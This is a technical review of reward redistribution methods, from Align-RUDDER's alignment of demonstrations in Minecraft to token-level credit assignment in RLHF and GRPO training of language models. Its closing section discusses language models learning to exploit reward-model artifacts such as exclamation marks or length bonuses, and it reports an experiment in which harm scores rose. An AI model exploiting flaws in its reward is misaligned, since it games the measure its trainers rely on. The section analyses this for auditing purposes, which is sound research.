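In the fifth step, the algorithm aligns a new episode to this table one event at a time and pays each step the change in the total score $S$:

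$$R_{t+1} = C\,\big[S(e_0, \dots, e_t) - S(e_0, \dots, e_{t-1})\big]$$

The constant $C$ scales the redistributed rewards to match the demonstrators' average return. Both demonstrations have a score of 5 and a return of 10, so $C = 2$. The first walk gets a reward of 2, the key 4 and the door 4. A second key gets nothing, because the table has only one column for a key. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end of the episode makes the redistributed rewards add up to the true return.

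### What the payments measure

Patil and colleagues write that alignment fits into RUDDER's framework "with all its theoretical guarantees". The correction does ensure return equivalence, but an optimal redistribution also requires rewards that match differences in Q-values, and alignment scores needn't match them. In the example, the agent has earned 6 after taking the key. This is the correct expected return only if the agent then opens the door 60% of the time, and the alignment contains no information about how often it does.

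When gaps carry no penalty, the redistributed rewards for events also can't be negative, because an unhelpful event can always be aligned with a gap without lowering the score. An agent that takes the key and gives up receives rewards of 2 and 4, then a correction of −6 at the end. The signal that the agent failed therefore comes as late as it did under the original reward.

Alignment also doesn't distinguish events that cause the reward from events that merely accompany them. If both players had also lit a lamp once, lighting it would earn as much as taking the key. A detour that only one player takes can score just as highly, because $q_{i,t}$ and $p_i$ are both halved. The group writes on its website, ml-jku, that an event gets more reward the more players share it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

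### Four rooms and eight rooms

The first tests used two grids, one of 12 by 12 squares with four rooms and one of 12 by 24 squares with eight rooms. The agent had to get from the first room to a target in the last within 200 steps, and received its reward only at the end. It had to leave the first room through a portal whose entrance moved between episodes, so copying the demonstrations was not enough.

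All the methods started by copying the demonstrators' actions (behavioural cloning). Patil and colleagues then counted the episodes each method needed to reach 80% of the demonstrators' average return, across 100 trials. With 2, 5 or 10 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER learned faster than all four competitors in both grids, with p-values no larger than about $10^{-8}$. The competitors included RUDDER with its LSTM, and behavioural cloning followed by ordinary Q-learning.

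With 50 or 100 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER was no longer significantly faster than either of its best competitors, cloning with Q-learning and DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations). The p-values against DQfD were 1.0, which in a one-sided test would mean DQfD was faster.

A smaller experiment in the four-room grid, with 10 runs per setting, suggests why. The researchers limited the number of event types and counted the episodes that Align-RUDDER needed:

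| Most event types allowed | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,782 | 2,378 | 7,624 | 18 | 14 |
| 5 | 4,462 | 1,277 | 7,892 | 19 | 14 |
| 8 to 15 | 985 | 1,417 | 1,372 | 19 | 14 |

With 50 demonstrations, the agent learned the task in under 20 episodes however crude the events were. Cloning had probably done most of the work by then, leaving little for the redistribution to improve. With 2 or 10 demonstrations, too few event types slowed learning several-fold. (The results for 8, 10, 12 and 15 types are identical, presumably because the clustering never produced more than 8, so they don't show that larger numbers are harmless.)

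The comparison with the LSTM version is flawed because Align-RUDDER estimated its Q-values with one of RUDDER's methods, while the LSTM version used Q-learning. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the learning method rather than the alignment.

### A diamond in one episode out of a thousand

The Minecraft task came from a 2019 competition. Its rules allowed 8 million training samples and four days of computing, and each episode lasted at most 15 minutes. The competition offered intermediate rewards for useful items, but no entrant obtained a diamond. Patil and colleagues did not take part, but they kept to the sample limit and rewarded only the diamond.

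Each state consisted of the picture on the screen and the player's inventory. Clustering the changes between states gave 19 types of event, all of which turned out to be changes in the inventory, such as gaining a log or an iron ingot. The researchers aligned the ten shortest demonstrations that ended with a diamond. They made a sub-goal of every position whose redistributed reward, averaged over the demonstrations, exceeded a threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of one player's detours. This produced a chain of 31 sub-tasks.

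Separate sub-agents learned the different kinds of sub-task, first by cloning and then by practising with PPO. A main agent called on them in the order given by the alignment but could depart from it. The full system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of episodes.

ml-jku compares this with an imaginary agent that completes each of the 31 sub-tasks half the time. It would succeed in $0.5^{31}$ of episodes, or about one in two billion, which makes Align-RUDDER two million times better. But no real competitor had that success rate. It is more informative to work backwards from the result: a success rate of 80% on every sub-task would give a diamond in about 0.1% of episodes. The actual rates were higher early in the chain and lower towards the end, where the agents had less data to learn from.

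Only the alignment was limited to ten demonstrations. The sub-agents learned from pieces of all the available demonstrations, including recordings of easier tasks. The main set alone had 117 demonstrations, 67 of which reached a diamond. In their conference talk, Patil and colleagues made the more careful claim that ten demonstrations were enough "to identify key events".

The size of the reward for each sub-goal may not have mattered much either. ml-jku notes that in Minecraft the reward can be spread uniformly over the sub-goals, because the alignment already puts them in a workable order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that alignment can find sub-goals than that it gives each event the right amount of credit.

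Patil and colleagues call Align-RUDDER the first "pure learning method" to mine a diamond, meaning that it also learned its sub-goals. Another system, ForgER++, had obtained a diamond in 0.0667% of episodes, but it found its sub-goals with a hand-designed rule and had no limit on training steps. The success rates of Align-RUDDER and ForgER++ are both so low that the difference between them could easily be chance.

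### Later diamond miners

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and improves by practising inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. In the *Nature* version, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks.

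DreamerV3 was trained without human play, so in that respect its achievement is more impressive than Align-RUDDER's. But it received small rewards for progress, according to ZME Science, whereas Align-RUDDER had to find the intermediate steps itself. DreamerV3 needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, as Scientific American (2025) reports, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. Align-RUDDER's 8 million samples equal four to five days of play if each is one frame, but its human demonstrations greatly reduced the searching it had to do.

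Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) also practises inside a learned model, and a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks towards the diamond. These later systems mine diamonds without solving Align-RUDDER's problem of discovering the sub-goals when only the diamond earns a reward.

### Reading a strategy off the alignment

Patil and colleagues suggest that the alignment can also explain an agent's strategy. In Minecraft the alignment is easy to read because every event is a change in the inventory. The sequence leads from logs and planks through wooden and stone pickaxes to iron ore, a furnace, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. It leaves out dirt, which players pick up by accident while digging, and torches, which most of the ten players didn't use even though they were digging in near darkness.

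This mainly explains the human players' behaviour. It also describes the trained agent at the level of sub-tasks, because the researchers built the agent to follow the same sequence. But it doesn't show how a sub-agent recognises a tree or why it fails to find iron. Aligning the agent's own episodes with the human sequence can show where they depart from it, which locates a failure but doesn't explain it.

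The most direct test of whether the redistributed reward goes to the right events used a much simpler game, in which the agent had to collect a key and then open a chest. Patil and colleagues counted an important event as detected if its redistributed reward was above the episode's average. After training on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, alignment detected 96% of the important events on average and the LSTM 46%. The test is lenient, though. In a 32-step episode where most redistributed rewards are near zero, almost any noticeable reward is above average, and the measure doesn't count rewards given to irrelevant events as errors.

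For Minecraft, Align-RUDDER charts how often human players, cloned agents and agents with further training completed each step of the sequence. The chart doesn't test whether the steps were necessary. An intervention could test this by removing one sub-goal, retraining the agent and checking whether it still finds diamonds. The game's rules provide a partial check, because a player can't mine iron ore without a stone pickaxe or diamonds without an iron one. In a task without such rules, the alignment wouldn't show whether a step was necessary or just a habit of the ten fastest players.

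### When the demonstrations don't line up

Merging events to stay under the limit of about 20 types can put an important event in the same cluster as an irrelevant one, and the alignment then can't separate them. This step was unusually easy in Minecraft because the state included the inventory, which served as a list of the agent's achievements. An agent with only a camera would have no such list.

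The method also assumes that the demonstrators followed the same strategy. If one player opens the door with a key and another climbs through a window, the important events in their demonstrations don't match. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that when the demonstrations share no events, the whole reward goes into the correction at the end and is as delayed as before. ClustalW first groups similar demonstrations, so the algorithm can align each strategy separately, but this requires at least two demonstrations of each.

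Even players with the same plan can be hard to align if they carry it out in a different order. Suppose a door needs both a red key and a blue key, and one player takes the red key first while the other takes the blue key first. An alignment has to preserve the order of events, so it can match only one of the keys, although both are necessary.

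## Splitting a language model's reward over its tokens

A language model trained on human feedback has the same problem as the Minecraft agent, on a smaller scale. It chooses hundreds of tokens, one at a time, and gets a single reward after the last one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the better response a higher score:

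$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well, usually with a small penalty for behaving too differently from how it did originally.

Credit assignment should be easier for language models than in Atari games. The reward comes from a neural network, so an attribution method can explain the reward directly, without a return predictor that may be wrong. Researchers can also change a word and score the response again.

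### Dividing one score among three tokens

Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the language model answers "Not safe!" in three tokens. These are the reward model's invented scores when some of the tokens are blank:

| Tokens present | None | Not | safe | ! | Not safe | Not ! | safe ! | Not safe ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

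The exclamation mark adds 2 points whatever the other words are, so it is an artifact.

**Attention weights.** *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the score by the attention that the reward model's last layer pays to each token when it computes the score. If $\alpha_t$ is token $t$'s weight, averaged over the attention heads and rescaled so that the weights of the response sum to 1, the token gets

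$$r_t = \alpha_t\,R(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the payments are 1.2, 1.8 and 3. The reward model has already computed the weights, so this costs almost nothing.

These attention weights, like SECRET's, don't measure contributions. They are also never negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the total. The paper acknowledges this sign problem, but it is more serious than it looks because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Subtracting 10 from every score wouldn't change how the model ranks responses, but our response would now score −4 and every token would get a penalty.

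**Shapley values.** *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) blanks out parts of the response, scores what remains, and credits each part with the average number of points it adds. In the example, "Not" adds 1 point without "safe" and 7 with it, so it gets 4. "Safe" subtracts 3 points without "Not" and adds 3 with it, so it gets 0. The exclamation mark gets 2.

For longer responses, Cao and colleagues treat whole phrases or sentences as units and assign each unit's reward to its last token. They also group neighbouring units and add or remove most groups as a block. This gives Owen values, an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially. The method still assumes that the reward model gives meaningful scores to text with missing pieces, although it wasn't trained on such text.

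**Hidden states.** A reward model normally computes its score from its hidden state, the list of numbers it holds after reading the last token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same final layer to the hidden state after every token and pay the change in the score:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

The token rewards are 1, 3 and 2. They add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is 0 in this example. RED needs no extra training, although a later survey describes it as fitting a linear probe to the hidden states.

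The formula comes from RUDDER, but RUDDER trains its predictor to forecast the final return at every step. A reward model is trained only on whole responses, so its score after "Not" may be its score for the one-word answer "Not". If the language model almost always continues with "safe!", a good forecast after "Not" would already be close to 6, and the last two tokens would get almost none of the reward.

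**Learned weights.** Koo and colleagues (2025) start from token scores produced by methods such as SHAP or LIME and, as Cao and colleagues describe it, learn how to combine them into a reward. An outer loop of Bayesian optimisation, a search method for experiments that are slow to run, tries different weights and keeps those that train a better language model. Because the weights are chosen to help training, the final token rewards are harder to interpret as an explanation of the overall score.

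| Method | Not | safe | ! | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Attention weights | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| RED | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

All five schemes preserve the total reward, so the same language models remain optimal. But Shapley values can mislead a learner that adds up only future rewards, as integrated gradients did with the key and the door. After "Not", the learner earns 2 points whether it continues with "safe!" or only "!", because Shapley values credit "Not" with the 3 points that "safe" adds. With RED, the two continuations earn 5 and 2 points, which correctly differ by 3.

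The papers on attention weights and Shapley values both appeal to the theory of reward shaping, which requires a potential that depends only on the text so far. But under both methods, an early token's reward can depend on later text.

### Gains over an even split

An even split shows how much a learner gains just from receiving rewards earlier. Both papers include one in their tests on writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests. The language models were GPT-2 for the reviews, OpenLLaMA-7B for the requests, and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) or Pythia-1B for the summaries. The table gives the average reward:

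| Method and task | Reward at the end | Even split | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Attention, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Attention, requests | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Shapley, reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Shapley, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Shapley, requests | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The attention results are averages over training, while the Shapley results come from test sets after training, so only figures within the same row are comparable. Attention weights clearly beat an even split on reviews. On requests, the even split accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, and on summaries the differences are within the margin of error.

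The two papers also report opposite results for the even split compared with a reward at the end. In the first, the even split does worse on reviews and better on requests, and the second reports the reverse. Cao and colleagues built on the first paper's code for both tasks, so the ranking seems to depend on details of training or measurement.

Language models used as judges also preferred the new methods' responses. One judge chose the attention-trained model's responses over those from ordinary RLHF 69.3% of the time. SCAR beat ordinary RLHF in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on requests. It beat attention weights in 60.3% on summaries and 54.9% on requests. None of these comparisons included a model trained with the reward split evenly over tokens.

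Computing Shapley values for every token took 48 GPU hours per 1,000 training steps on the summaries. Computing them for phrases instead cut this to 7 hours with similar rewards, and the phrase version then did better per GPU hour than the less compute-intensive methods.

Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used Nectar, a collection of questions with ranked answers, and the same Reddit summaries. The last two columns give the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning, minus the percentage it found worse:

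| Task and model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4, PPO | GPT-4, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.22 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

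RED raised the reward in every case, though only from 0.218 to 0.222 for LLaMA's summaries. GPT-4's verdict improved clearly in three cases and hardly changed in the other three. For LLaMA 3 on questions, RED won more comparisons but also lost more. So a higher reward didn't reliably mean better responses, at least according to GPT-4.

Splitting the reward by attention weights did worse than plain PPO in this study. With LLaMA on the questions, it reached a reward of −0.43, against 1.46 for PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that the weights don't capture what the reward model gives credit for.

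### Gradients within a reasoning step

A solution to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the usual reward depends only on the final answer. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples several solutions to each problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on how that solution's reward compares with the group's average. A process reward model scores each step of the solution, but a step may still contain hundreds of tokens.

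Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide the step's score with gradients. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a neutral "null" token takes its place. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run for every token, so they estimate it from the slope:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

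Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the embedding of the null token. This estimate is gradient times input with a baseline. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate every token's influence, but the estimate fails where the reward model's output is flat.

Each token in a step with score $R_s$ then receives

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i\,R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

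with $\eta = 0.5$, on top of its credit from GRPO. The first term keeps attribution errors small, because every token's reward lies between $R_s$ and $1.5\,R_s$ however wrong the weights are. The rewards don't add up to the step's score, so return equivalence doesn't apply.

The formula uses the size of each token's influence but ignores its sign. For example, if a step has a score of 1 and its three tokens have influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 1.30, 1.15 and 1.05. The second token gets a larger reward than the third even though it lowered the score. Keeping the sign would give rewards of 1.30, 0.85 and 1.05.

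The version that ignores sign nevertheless worked better, averaging 53.8% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks against 52.6% for the signed version. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative influences don't balance within a step. The scores may also be better at showing which tokens matter than at showing whether they helped.

The next table gives average accuracies in per cent. The last model answers questions about images and has its own five benchmarks:

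| Model | GRPO | GRPO with token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 54.9 | 57.5 |

These comparisons overstate the benefit of dividing the reward, because plain GRPO had no process reward model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving every token in a step the same process reward raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%. Attribution therefore accounts for the other 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained.

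Even 3.2 points is surprising. The weights in a step sum to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token receives only 0.5% more than it would under equal credit. Doubling $\eta$ to 1 gave 53.2% and halving it gave 53.5%, so the strength of the redistribution hardly mattered as long as there was some. A few tokens with very large weights might explain this, but the tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so chance can't be ruled out.

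In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third as many training steps. Each step takes more compute because it includes a forward and a backward pass through the process reward model.

### Several rewards at once

Some tasks have several rewards, each from a program that checks one requirement. For example, a database query may earn one reward for correct format, one for running without an error and one for returning the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, separately compares each reward with the group's average for that reward, but then adds up the results and gives every token the same credit.

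*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each reward separately. Its method, MRTPO, feeds a finished response back through the language model twice. The first prompt contains all the information available to the checking programs, such as the required format, the error message and the reference query. The second leaves out the information for one reward, $k$. If leaving it out changes the model's predicted probabilities for token $t$, the token is relevant to that reward.

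The relevance $q_{k,t}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1. The token's share of the credit has the weight

$$w_{k,t} = (1 - \beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}$$

where $\bar{q}_k$ is the average relevance in the response and $\beta = 0.5$. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total.

Suppose a response has four tokens, a format tag and three words of a query, the last of which is wrong. Its credit is +1 for format and −1 for the result:

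| | Tag | Word 1 | Word 2 | Wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to format | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relevance to result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Format credit | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Result credit | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With an even split the two rewards cancel, and the model learns nothing from any of the tokens.

Compared with GDPO, MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 71.6% to 73.2% for the 7B version. The first gain is smaller than GDPO's standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs. On instruction following, the average rose by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. On tool calling, the final gains for the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models were mostly below one point, but the 1.5B model learned the format much sooner with MRTPO. After 10 steps, it used the correct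 format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% with GDPO.

Zhai and colleagues write that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, one of the instruction-following benchmarks, where responses had 5 to 13 rewards in training. But averaged over all benchmarks, instruction following gained less than database queries, which had only three rewards.

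A training step took 10 to 20% longer than with GDPO. The increase is modest because the method skips any reward that is the same for every response in the group, which left only 12 to 21% of the response–reward pairs to replay.

### What a gain proves

Uneven credit might help whichever tokens receive it, so a gain over an even split doesn't show that the attributions are right. Zhai and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights within each response. For the 7B query model, shuffling lowered accuracy from 73.15% to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO's 71.55%. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.56%. This is good evidence that it mattered which tokens got the credit, at least for this model and task.

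The other papers offer weaker controls. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tried attention weights from the language model instead of the reward model, and these did about as well as giving the reward only at the end. Wu and colleagues tried several null tokens, and using the end-of-response marker gave an accuracy of 50.3%, about the same as equal credit within a step. Poor attributions removed the gain in both cases, which suggests that the content of the scores mattered.

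Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's per-token rewards, with the same spread as the rewards themselves, and corrected the total at the last token. RED still did better than a single reward at the end. This shows that RED tolerates errors in its per-token rewards, but not how purely random rewards would perform, because the noisy rewards still contained the original ones.

None of these controls establishes that a token with a large share of the reward caused the score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, establishing this requires returning to the exact state before the token, letting the same policy continue from both the actual token and an alternative, and comparing the average rewards. Scores from a reward model or another critic are only proxies until someone checks them against such a test.

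Blanking out a word and rescoring the response doesn't account for what the language model would have written instead. Without "Not", our response scores −1 instead of 6, so the reward model's score clearly depends on the word. But if the language model hadn't begun with "Not", it might have written "Never eat it!" and scored just as well. SCAR measures a word's effect on the score with the rest of the response fixed, but an agent choosing its next token needs to know the effect when the rest can change too.

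Zhai and colleagues compared their relevance scores with the part of a response that a checking program reads. If the instruction is to end with a certain phrase, for example, the program reads only that phrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the relevance. Over all satisfied instructions, the text that the program read made up 10.1% of the tokens and received 27.6% of the relevance. That is more than an even share, but most of the relevance still fell on text that the program didn't read. Mixing the scores with the even split raises the relevant part's share of the credit only from about 10% to 19%.

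### Faults in the reward model

Redistribution can't correct a reward model that relies on an artifact. In the mushroom example, "Not safe!" scores 2 points more than "Not safe", and every method that preserves each response's total reward keeps this difference. RED and Shapley values also assign the 2 points to the exclamation mark, so the language model may learn faster to add one than it would if the whole reward came at the end.

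*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that better optimisation could make a language model exploit such faults more. This didn't happen in its experiments, but the paper didn't explore the question fully. Zhai and colleagues give a similar warning about misspecified rewards.

A related problem appeared in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, which used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. When they added RED to RLOO, another training algorithm, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the harm score rose from 0.85 to 2.05 and the share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%. The language model also did worse on the training objective, which was half the difference between the two scores, even though return equivalence had left that objective unchanged.

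The same token scores can help people inspect a reward model. If exclamation marks receive about 2 points in hundreds of unrelated responses, an auditor can rescore the responses without them. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps and found that learned reward functions often relied on incidental features of the environment. But they also found that the maps often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward.

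Attention weights are a poor starting point for such an audit. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the final full stop of a film review received much of the credit while important earlier words got almost none. An auditor who treated the weights as contributions would suspect that the reward model relied on punctuation. Deleting the full stop and rescoring the review would test this.

A preference for long responses is harder to detect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points for every token. A response of 300 tokens then gets 6 points for its length, but RED adds only 0.02 to each token's reward, so no token stands out. Attention weights assign the 6 points to the tokens that receive attention, so the length bonus looks like credit for those words. Wu and colleagues' method replaces tokens without shortening the response, so its influence scores can't detect the bonus. An auditor would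 have to suspect length first, then pad or shorten responses without changing their meaning and compare the total scores.
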